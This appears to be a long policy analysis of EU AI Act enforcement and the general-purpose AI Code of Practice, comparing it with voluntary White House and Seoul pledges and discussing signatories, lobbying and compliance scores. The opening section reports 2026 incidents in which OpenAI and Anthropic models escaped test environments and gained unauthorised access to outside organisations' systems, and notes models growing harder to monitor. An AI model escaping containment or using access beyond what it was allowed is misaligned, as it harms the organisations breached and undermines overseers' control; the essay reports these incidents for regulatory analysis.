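The AI Office faced a harder case after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

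OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission had described this escalation from dialogue to formal powers. The news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) shows that the requests had gone out by 9 October, when the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping control.

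The panel then helped write further questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The AI Office asked the companies about every case of a model breaching its containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. In November it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

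Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treats them as a test of the law's limits. Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

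The Commission could argue that a company that couldn't contain its model during testing had failed to assess the risks properly. That argument looks stronger for a model already on sale in the EU than for one that had never left the laboratory, to which the exemption seems to apply quite directly. If the Commission pursues the matter and the companies resist, the Court of Justice will have to decide. Under the pledges, nobody has authority to decide whether an escape during testing breaks a promise to keep models safe.

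Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any order under Article 93 or any fine against a model provider.

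The AI Office has gone four months without imposing a fine, but that isn't evidence of timidity. The Commission also directly enforces the EU's law on online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but Christoph notes that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic open this winter, the AI Office will have moved at a similar pace.

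### A small office and companies' own word

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff, with 38 (about a quarter) in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The exact number of enforcers depends on the date and on who counts as one.

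Critics disagree about the best response. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger AI risk management, wants the AI Office to concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as are on the current AI safety team. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continued in the autumn.

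In response, the Commission points partly to the 38 more posts it has proposed for the AI Office, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter if they remain in the EU's 2027 budget after negotiations. The scientific panel provides expertise, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises on testing and evaluation. The Commission also says it has built the structures and skills it needs to use its powers and will keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

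The Commission would face political pressure even with more staff. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price. Most of the leading model providers are American, so a first fine under the AI Act could bring a similar reaction.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

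This seems the stronger criticism, because so far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. If a company claims in its Model Report that a model failed every serious hacking test, the AI Office can formally request the test records and a fuller explanation. Possible fines for misleading answers give the company a reason to be honest. But a request can't reveal a weakness that the company's own tests missed. To find one, the AI Office or its experts would have to test the model themselves under Article 92, and the Commission had not announced any such evaluation by early December.

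## Does a higher score mean that the Code asks more of firms?

The Code scores higher than the pledges on most counts, but the scores measure only how law-like a text is. To find out how much the Code requires, we have to compare it with what AI developers did before it existed.

### The combined scores

| Text | Obligation (0–5) | Precision (0–4) | Dispute resolution (0–6) | Rule-making and implementation (0–7) | Type |
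|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 0–1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | **VIII** |
| Seoul commitments | 0–1 | 1–2 | 0 | 0–1 | **VIII** |
| The Code alone | 1 | 3 | 0–1 | 2 | **IV** |
| The Code, read with the Act | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6–7 | **I** |

The precision scores are medians. The last column uses a simpler classification by Abbott and colleagues, who rate each dimension as either high or low and so get eight types of agreement:

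| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | TRIPS |
| II | High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| III | High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| IV | Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN plan on environment and development |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention |
| VI | Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank |
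| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |

Abbott and colleagues don't give numerical cut-offs, but their examples suggest some. They rate the Vienna Ozone Convention's obligation as high even though most of its commitments are close to hortatory, so a 2 seems to be enough for high obligation. The Helsinki Final Act counts as precise with a score of 2–3, so the cut-off for precision is somewhere between 2 and 3. They rate Agenda 21's delegation as moderate although only relatively weak UN agencies carry it out, so a 2 for rule-making and implementation should also be enough for moderate delegation.

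With these cut-offs, both pledges belong in type VIII. The Seoul commitments include a dated promise to publish a Framework, which would be type VII on its own, but most of the Seoul text is vaguer. If a score of 2 counted as precise, the White House commitments would move up to type VII, but the Seoul commitments, with a median of 1.5, would stay in type VIII.

The Code on its own is the hardest to classify. It counts as type IV only because signatories send confidential documents to the AI Office. Someone who considers this too weak to count as delegation would put the Code in type VII with the Helsinki Final Act.

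Read with the Act, the Code belongs in type I, along with much of European Community law. The obligations of a company that hasn't signed the Code are closer to type II, because Article 55 binds the company and the Commission can enforce it, but the wording is vague. In these terms, signing mainly makes a company's obligations more precise.

### How far the types depend on the coder

A stricter coder might treat every measure that relies on words like "appropriate" and "adequate" as vague. The Code's precision score would then fall to 1–2 on risk thresholds and to 2 on outside evaluation and model weights. The deadlines for incidents and reports would keep their high scores, but the median would drop from 3 to 2.

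Another coder might argue that an agreement is only as strong as its weakest provision. The Code's weakest provision is the promise to publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary", which is vague and has little support in the Act.

| Text | Main coding | "Appropriate" counts as vague | Weakest provision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | VIII | VIII | VIII |
| Seoul commitments | VIII | VIII | VIII |
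| The Code alone | IV | VI | VIII |
| The Code, read with the Act | I | II | VI |

The move from type I to type II matters little, since Abbott and colleagues consider many type II agreements virtually equal to type I. The fall to type VI is much larger and shows that the Code's high overall score doesn't apply to every promise in it.

Abbott and colleagues also warn against treating their types as a strict ranking. They think a precise but non-binding text (VII) could reasonably count as more legalized than a vague one with modest delegation (VI). If one coder put the White House commitments in VII and the Code alone in VI, the types wouldn't show which was more legalized. The four separate scores still would show this, because even on the stricter reading the Code alone scores at least as high as the White House commitments on each ladder.

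### What developers were already doing

The main evidence about existing practice comes from the safety frameworks that companies have published. METR checked twelve of them for nine common elements, many of which correspond to measures in the Code:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
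| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

On these numbers, most of the Code looks familiar. But METR counted whether an element was present, not how firm or detailed it was.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same twelve companies in more depth. The researchers scored each company's framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. They gave vague phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm commitments. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all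 780 scores.

The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

The two studies give different impressions of the same documents. METR found that nine frameworks address when evaluations happen, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10 percent or less for committing to a regular schedule. Nine frameworks also include conditions for halting deployment, yet no company scored above 50 percent for a clear policy of stopping when its safeguards fall short. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances.

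The percentages don't measure how far each company was from complying with the Code. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues note that some criteria resemble provisions of the Code, but they leave a proper mapping to future work. They assessed only what companies wrote in their frameworks. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but got no credit for it because the practice wasn't in its framework. A company could also score well for a threshold that was far too lenient. Most of the researchers did this work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

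Both studies also date from December 2025, five months after the Code came out, and some companies had revised their frameworks by then. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, for example, calls for a new assessment if the case for a model's safety "has been materially undermined", a phrase from the Code. Some of what looks like existing practice may therefore be a response to the Code, so a mid-2025 baseline would probably be lower.

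### An example framework built from the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows more directly what a company has to add. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on existing company policies. The November version has a key that shows which text comes from the Code or the Act, which comes from a Californian law on frontier AI, and which comes from neither.

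The risk tiers are in the last category, because the Code requires tiers but doesn't say what they should contain. A model reaches METR's first tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The August version had only that tier, and the November version added a second at 40 hours. A company could choose quite different numbers.

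For biological and chemical weapons, METR bases its tier on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already introduced extra safeguards in case the models could help non-experts make such weapons. For harmful manipulation, the August version leaves the tier blank and only lists possible safeguards, although the Code requires a measurable tier for this risk.

The example also has a template for forecasts. A company gives the probability that it will exceed its highest tier so far within a certain number of months, with early, middle and late estimates, and explains its assumptions. METR leaves all these numbers blank too, which is natural for an imaginary developer, but its list of nine common elements also omits forecasts.

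METR doesn't think the example is state of the art or that it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so a company couldn't safely fill in the example's blanks and submit it.

### Common, rare and new measures

The table below sorts the Code's main measures by how common they were among the twelve companies with frameworks. The percentages are scores from Stelling and colleagues.

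| Group | Measure in the Code | What companies had in their frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Already common** | Safeguards against misuse | All 12 had some |
| | Security for model weights | 11 had some, in very different detail |
| | Risk tiers based on capabilities | 9 had thresholds, mostly without numbers |
| **Done by a few** | Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | OpenAI (90%), Anthropic and Microsoft (75%) explained their methods well; five companies scored 0% |
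| | Modelling how a risk could lead to harm | Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) went furthest |
| | A senior risk role | Anthropic (75%) described one in detail; three others mentioned something similar |
| **New to nearly all** | Full reports to a regulator | No common element covers this |
| | Forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier | No common element covers this |
| | Free access for outside evaluators to versions with the fewest safeguards | No common element covers this |
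| | Limits on interfering with evaluators' findings | All 12 scored 0% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Leading companies already produced much of the material that goes into a Model Report. Anthropic, for instance, wrote internal reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, published summaries, and promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its standard level. The Code mainly adds a regulator who gets the full document and can ask for more.

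Some of the contents are new too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work. The company must also report developments that change the risks, such as new training techniques or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. Companies tend to treat their technical plans as trade secrets, so they may find disclosing them harder to accept than another round of tests.

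Access to model versions with fewer safeguards is new mainly for outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI already tested such versions themselves, because testers may miss what a model can do if it refuses dangerous requests. Both had also agreed in 2024 to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models. The Code also gives outside evaluators access to the model's reasoning where available, and requires companies to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators.

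A senior risk role separate from product work is the weakest candidate for a new requirement. Few companies documented an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0 percent. But the Code doesn't strictly require the role, because a company can arrange things differently and defend its choice. The Code presumes that a company has defined responsibilities properly if, among other things, a senior executive who doesn't run research or products supports and monitors risk management. Even Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may not fit this presumption, since someone with a duty to reduce catastrophic risk could also run research.

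### Does the Code mostly codify existing practice?

There is a good case that it does. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, when METR introduced the idea. The Code's typical safeguards were also already familiar, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. Companies choose their own risk tiers and can express their risk estimates in words. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers themselves accept as best.

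Some companies had already promised more than the Code requires. OpenAI's framework covers important AI agents that the company uses only internally. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that models used only for a company's own research are outside the Code's scope, because the Act regulates only models on the EU market. This is a serious gap, since a model could escape human control before anyone sells it. The White House commitments are also more demanding than the Code on public reporting.

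CSET takes the opposite view, describing the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". It considers setting risk tiers in advance particularly important, because a company with a written limit can't quietly raise it when a profitable model is ready for release. A company can still revise its Framework, but it must record how and why in a changelog sent to the AI Office. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

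AI Frontiers adds that companies usually compared test results with capability thresholds, whereas the Code also requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The risk from a model that excels at finding software flaws, for example, also depends on how many criminals can use it and how quickly defenders can repair the flaws. None of the twelve companies defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) identifies a lack of clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable, so companies can't simply copy a competitor's approach.

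The Code also requires companies to cover more risks. AI Frontiers wrote in July 2025 that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks that every assessment must include. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. By December, Stelling and colleagues had found that one framework, Google DeepMind's, covered all four.

These sources are less independent than they look, because Henry Papadatos wrote the AI Frontiers article, co-wrote the Stelling study and gave feedback on the Code. The article also makes the Code look more demanding than it is by treating public summaries as a firm requirement, although companies have to publish them only when necessary.

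The disagreement is partly about what to count. If we count topics, the Code mostly codifies existing practice, because most of its measures have a precedent at some company. But no company was doing all of them, so requiring every company to do so can be demanding even if none of the measures is new. The strongest argument that the Code requires more is that it goes beyond the frameworks in what companies must show to outsiders.

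### A leading laboratory and a late adopter

The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that this meant matching the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria, for a score of 54 percent. The companies would then have very different distances to cover:

| Company | Starting score | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 20 points |
| The median company | 18% | 36 points |
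| Cohere | 8% | 46 points |
| A company with no framework | 0% | 54 points |

The real distances would differ, because the criteria don't come from the Code and companies may do more than they write down. Still, the same wording requires much more of some companies than of others.

A leading laboratory already had thresholds, a testing team and published reports on its models, but it still had gaps to fill, especially for its most dangerous future models. The Code requires firms to define at least one tier that a model hasn't yet reached, and to describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would need. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic hadn't defined the security it would need at ASL-4, the next safety level above its existing ones. OpenAI described security measures in detail for models with "High" capability but not for "Critical" ones.

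OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that its release would add little risk if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without similar protection. The Code has no such general clause. Anthropic could still make the argument, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

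By contrast, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI among six companies that had made the Seoul commitments but not yet published a safety framework. Mistral may have had internal procedures, but a company starting without a framework has to define its tiers, build or buy the tests, assign responsibilities and write its first Model Report. Even the measures in the "already common" group may be new to such a company.

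A late adopter also can't rely on public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found none that tested the capabilities most central to losing control of a model. It concluded that public benchmarks can't provide enough evidence for the Code's risk assessment on their own. METR's example framework lists some specialised tests for this risk, so a late adopter wouldn't have to invent everything, but it would need people who can run the tests and interpret the results.

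The Code's exemptions for weaker and similarly safe models reduce this burden for some late adopters. A company that is just catching up with the frontier gets less help, because each of its new models is likely to be clearly more capable than the last.

In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for systemic risk. They warn that the Act's computation threshold could soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. If it does neither, the Code will apply to more companies that start with few of the required practices in place, so it will require larger changes on average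 even if its text stays the same.

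## Which firms signed and which refused?

The Code has the most signatories of the three, even if it requires more of companies than the pledges did. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments, and twenty, counting later additions, made the Seoul commitments. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

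| Developers | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | **Whole Code** |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | **Whole Code** |
| xAI | No | Yes | **Safety and Security only** |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | **Refused** |
| Inflection AI, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Yes | No | No |
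| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | No | Yes | No |
| G42, Magic, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent (China) | No | No | No |

Seven of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments signed the whole Code. So did eight of the sixteen that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, or nine counting xAI, which signed only part of it. None of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) has signed the Code. Nine companies had made both pledges by the end of 2024, and all of them except Meta and Inflection signed the Code.

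The other 13 full signatories made neither pledge. Most are smaller European companies, such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Pleias in France, and few if any are likely to have a model with systemic risk. The European Commission lets such companies sign the Safety and Security chapter anyway, but expects them to specify which of their models it will cover. Its public list doesn't include this information, so readers can't tell how many of the 21 companies apply the chapter to a frontier model.

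An earlier list on the European Commission's website had 28 full signatories. The Commission has since removed eight small companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and added AI Studio Delta. Its page gives no reason for the removals. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't qualify, since only current or future model providers can sign.

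### Refusing and not signing

Nine of the sixteen White House companies haven't signed the Code, but Meta is the only one with a well-documented public refusal. Three of the others have little reason to sign. Palantir mostly builds on other companies' models, and Scale AI mainly supplies training data. Inflection largely stopped competing to build frontier models in 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Seven of the other thirteen White House companies signed.

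Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI are harder to classify, and it would be a mistake to count them as refusals equivalent to Meta's. They develop their own models, at least some of which could count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. A company that makes only image generators isn't necessarily outside the Code, since Black Forest Labs and Bria AI make them and both signed. But the Safety and Security chapter may not apply to any of the five, and a company with only the lighter duties on transparency and copyright may see little benefit in signing.

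### Meta

Meta was one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, and it also signed in Seoul. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected the Code to hold back frontier AI in Europe and harm European companies that want to build on the models.

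The European Commission rejects the charge about scope, arguing that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps companies meet the ones they already have. This is legally correct, because a company can comply in another way. But the Code contains many specific measures that are not in the Act, and the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with it. Meta therefore has a point that the Code affects companies that reject it.

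The charge was stronger against the earlier drafts. Fortune (2025) judged that the second draft, from December 2024, went substantially beyond the Act's wording. For example, companies would have had to make reasonable efforts to check whether datasets they got from others complied with copyright law. The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), and none requires such checks.

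Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainties is hard to assess because he didn't say what they were. The Commission advertises legal certainty as one of the main benefits of signing. That certainty isn't complete, since following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, but a company that designs its own approach has even less.

The claim about European companies seems weaker. Most firms that adapt someone else's model don't become providers under the Act, and the Code's transparency chapter gives them a right to information about that model. These firms would suffer if Meta responded to the Code by keeping its models out of Europe, but the Act would apply to those models even if the Code didn't exist.

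Kaplan cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and SAP, to show that he wasn't alone. TipRanks quotes him as saying that they asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation. That supports his view that European business was worried about the rules, but a company could want a delay without objecting to the Code's contents, and still sign.

Kaplan had raised a more specific objection at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, where he called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, Agence Europe reported. Some of the Code's measures are harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the company can't recall copies on other people's computers and sees little of how people use them. Refusing to sign doesn't solve this problem. The Act exempts open-source providers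 from some documentation duties but not from the duties on systemic risk, so Meta still has to show the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the Act.

### xAI

xAI's decision is surprising if one assumes that companies avoid the most demanding commitments. It signed the longest and strictest chapter and turned down the two that apply to every provider. In its statement of 31 July 2025, quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI said that it supports AI safety. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

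Many rights holders had the opposite complaint about copyright. During the drafting, Euronews (2025) reported that publishers and rights holders were mainly concerned that the rules would violate EU copyright law. The drafters had to compromise on a question that AI companies and authors were also disputing in court. xAI's choice may therefore reflect its exposure to copyright disputes more than the work the chapter requires, although its statement doesn't mention any lawsuits.

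xAI signed only one chapter, so it cannot use the Code to show that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright duties, which still apply to it.

In its partial signature, xAI agreed to send the AI Office its Framework and Model Reports, so at least one critic of the Code was willing to show a regulator its safety work. This also complicates one explanation of Meta's refusal, that companies accept pledges but won't give a regulator that access.

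### The Chinese developers

Zhipu AI made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI followed in February 2025, but none of the three has signed the Code. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent have not signed it either, and they made neither the White House nor the Seoul pledges. TechInformed noted the absence of Chinese companies when the first signatories became public in August 2025, and no large Chinese developer had joined by September 2026.

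Weak models don't explain these companies' absence. By January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot had released models that competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of benchmarks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although OpenAI already had a much stronger model by then. The Act also applies to Chinese companies that provide AI systems used in the EU, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains.

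Several Chinese developers have made voluntary safety commitments of their own, which the Carnegie Endowment compares with those of Western firms. The Code differs from these, and from the Seoul commitments, because it involves giving a foreign authority confidential documents about a company's best models. That could be enough to deter a Chinese company, especially one that earns little money in Europe. Companies that release their models for download and leave European companies to run them may also see less need for a good relationship with the AI Office. These explanations are guesses, since none of the Chinese companies seems to have explained its decision in public.

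### Why the others signed

The Commission offered signatories less paperwork, more legal certainty and more trust. In the first year it also offered leniency to signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment, and the AI Office promised to work closely with signatories in particular so they could keep releasing models in Europe without delays. For a company that launches a new model every few months, avoiding delays could matter more than a smaller chance of a fine, especially as the Commission couldn't impose fines in the first year.

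When the Commission published the first list of signatories, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that these companies could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI and Anthropic have since received formal questions about their safety incidents, so signing hasn't protected them from scrutiny when something goes wrong.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave another reason when he told Reuters that the company would probably sign. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The AI Office now chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which gives signatories a regular forum for this engagement.

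Some firms signed the code despite objecting to it. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google said it would sign but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. An executive at Alphabet, its parent company, had complained in February that the draft went too far on copyright and outside testing. CCIA Europe, a lobby group that represents companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the burden of the final text "disproportionate", according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Amazon and Google still signed. Meta refused, though its complaints were similar to Google's, so the complaints alone can't explain who signed.

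### Lobbying over the drafts

Industry groups began pushing for a weaker Code well before the final version. In early January 2025, eight digital lobby groups told the Commission that the draft added requirements the Act didn't contain. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta made the same case in a confidential paper, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach".

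An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, has a more detailed list of demands from early 2025. Comparing them with the final Code gives a rough idea of what industry got:

| What the paper objected to or wanted | The final Code |
|---|---|
| Size bands instead of exact parameter counts | Bands for national authorities and business customers, a more exact figure for the AI Office |
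| No prescribed performance indicators | No such indicators |
| Unclear duties to check datasets acquired from others | No measure on such datasets |
| Excessive public reporting | Summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Mandatory risk assessments by outsiders | Outside evaluation, with exemptions |
| Reports every six months | Updates at least every six months for the most capable models |

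Industry got most of what it wanted in the first four rows and much less in the last two. The table can't show that lobbying caused the changes, because the drafters received comments from many sides and had their own reasons for leaving out performance indicators, which could have gone out of date quickly. The paper itself argues that badly chosen indicators would distract companies from making their models safer.

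Critics think companies had too much influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded in April 2025 that technology firms "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The Commission had a practical reason to talk to these companies, since a Code that none of them signed would have been of little use. Their ability to refuse also gave them leverage that civil society groups didn't have.

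### The US government

The Trump administration opposed the Code while most of the large American developers were preparing to sign it. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter arguing against adopting the draft in its current form. The letter isn't public, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that the mission called the Code excessively burdensome (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). The administration offered to have its technology experts explain the concerns to EU officials.

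Meta had hoped for this kind of support. In February, Kaplan said the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure officials understood its experience in Europe. His remarks don't prove that Meta prompted the letter.

An EU official told Euronews in May that American companies remained "very proactive" on the Code and hadn't changed their attitude under the new administration. The lists of signatories fit that account. After the Commission released the first signatories, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. "Forcing" seems too strong, because Meta refused and kept its right to operate in Europe. But companies that refused the Code still faced rules, which wasn't the case with the pledges.

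### Do deeper agreements attract fewer parties?

A common argument about international agreements is that they can be deep or have many members, but rarely both. Each party joins only if it expects to gain more than it loses, so stricter requirements deter those with the most to lose or the least to gain.

Suppose four AI companies would accept at most 5, 10, 20 and 40 extra days of testing per model. All four would sign a pledge of 5 extra days, which would produce 20 days in total. Only two would sign a deeper pledge of 20 days, but it would produce 40. Losing signatories can therefore be a sign that an agreement has become more useful, provided the companies that leave aren't the most dangerous ones.

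The three lists give the argument mixed support. Fewer than half of the White House companies signed the Code, which fits the argument. But some of the companies that didn't sign had little reason to, and the total number of signatories went up. Comparing the totals also isn't a fair test, because the White House announced a selected group of companies, while any model provider can sign the Code.

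The large American developers make a better comparison, since they all had a clear reason to consider the Safety and Security chapter. Of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, only Meta refused it. xAI also fits the argument badly, because it accepted the Safety and Security chapter, which is the most demanding, and turned down the easier ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign. Both had signed the whole Code, which has far more legal force, and this suggests that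 depth isn't the main thing that puts companies off.

Stan also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and drafted this agreement. Meta will evidently make safety commitments when it has a large part in writing them and no foreign regulator enforces them. We can't tell from a single company which of these conditions matters more.

The biggest problem with using the Code to test the argument is that companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act. Suppose following the Code would cost a company €10 million a year. If it refused, it would still have to spend €8 million on testing and security to meet its legal duties, plus €4 million on persuading the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, so signing would save it €2 million. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing, and the company would need at least €10 million in other benefits to justify signing.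 High participation could therefore mean that refusing is expensive, even if the Code is deep.

Companies may also differ mainly in how much it would cost them to make their case to the AI Office without signing. A company with a large legal department and existing safety procedures might need only €1 million to do this, and would then save money by refusing to sign. So a company that doesn't sign isn't necessarily less careful about safety than one that does.

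If the drafters softened some provisions to keep the leading companies on board, they were already trading strictness for participation before anyone signed. The final list would then show how many companies accepted the compromise, but we couldn't tell from it how many would have accepted the second draft.

The period since August 2026 is a slightly better test, because the promised leniency has ended and signatories can leave at any time. All eight full signatories that had made the Seoul commitments were still on the Commission's list in September, a month after it gained the power to fine them. But one month is a short time, and a company that left so soon after enforcement began would have attracted the AI Office's attention.

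## Did firms keep their promises?

A company can stay on a list of signatories without doing what it promised. Researchers have scored every White House signatory in detail, and anyone can check which Seoul signatories have published a Framework. Outsiders know much less about how companies act under the Code, because companies send most of their reports to the AI Office in confidence.

### The White House scores

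Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They gave a company one point for each of the 30 indicators it met according to its own publications, and didn't use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. On average, companies got 53 percent of the points.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
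| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Apple made the commitments only five months before the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen months.

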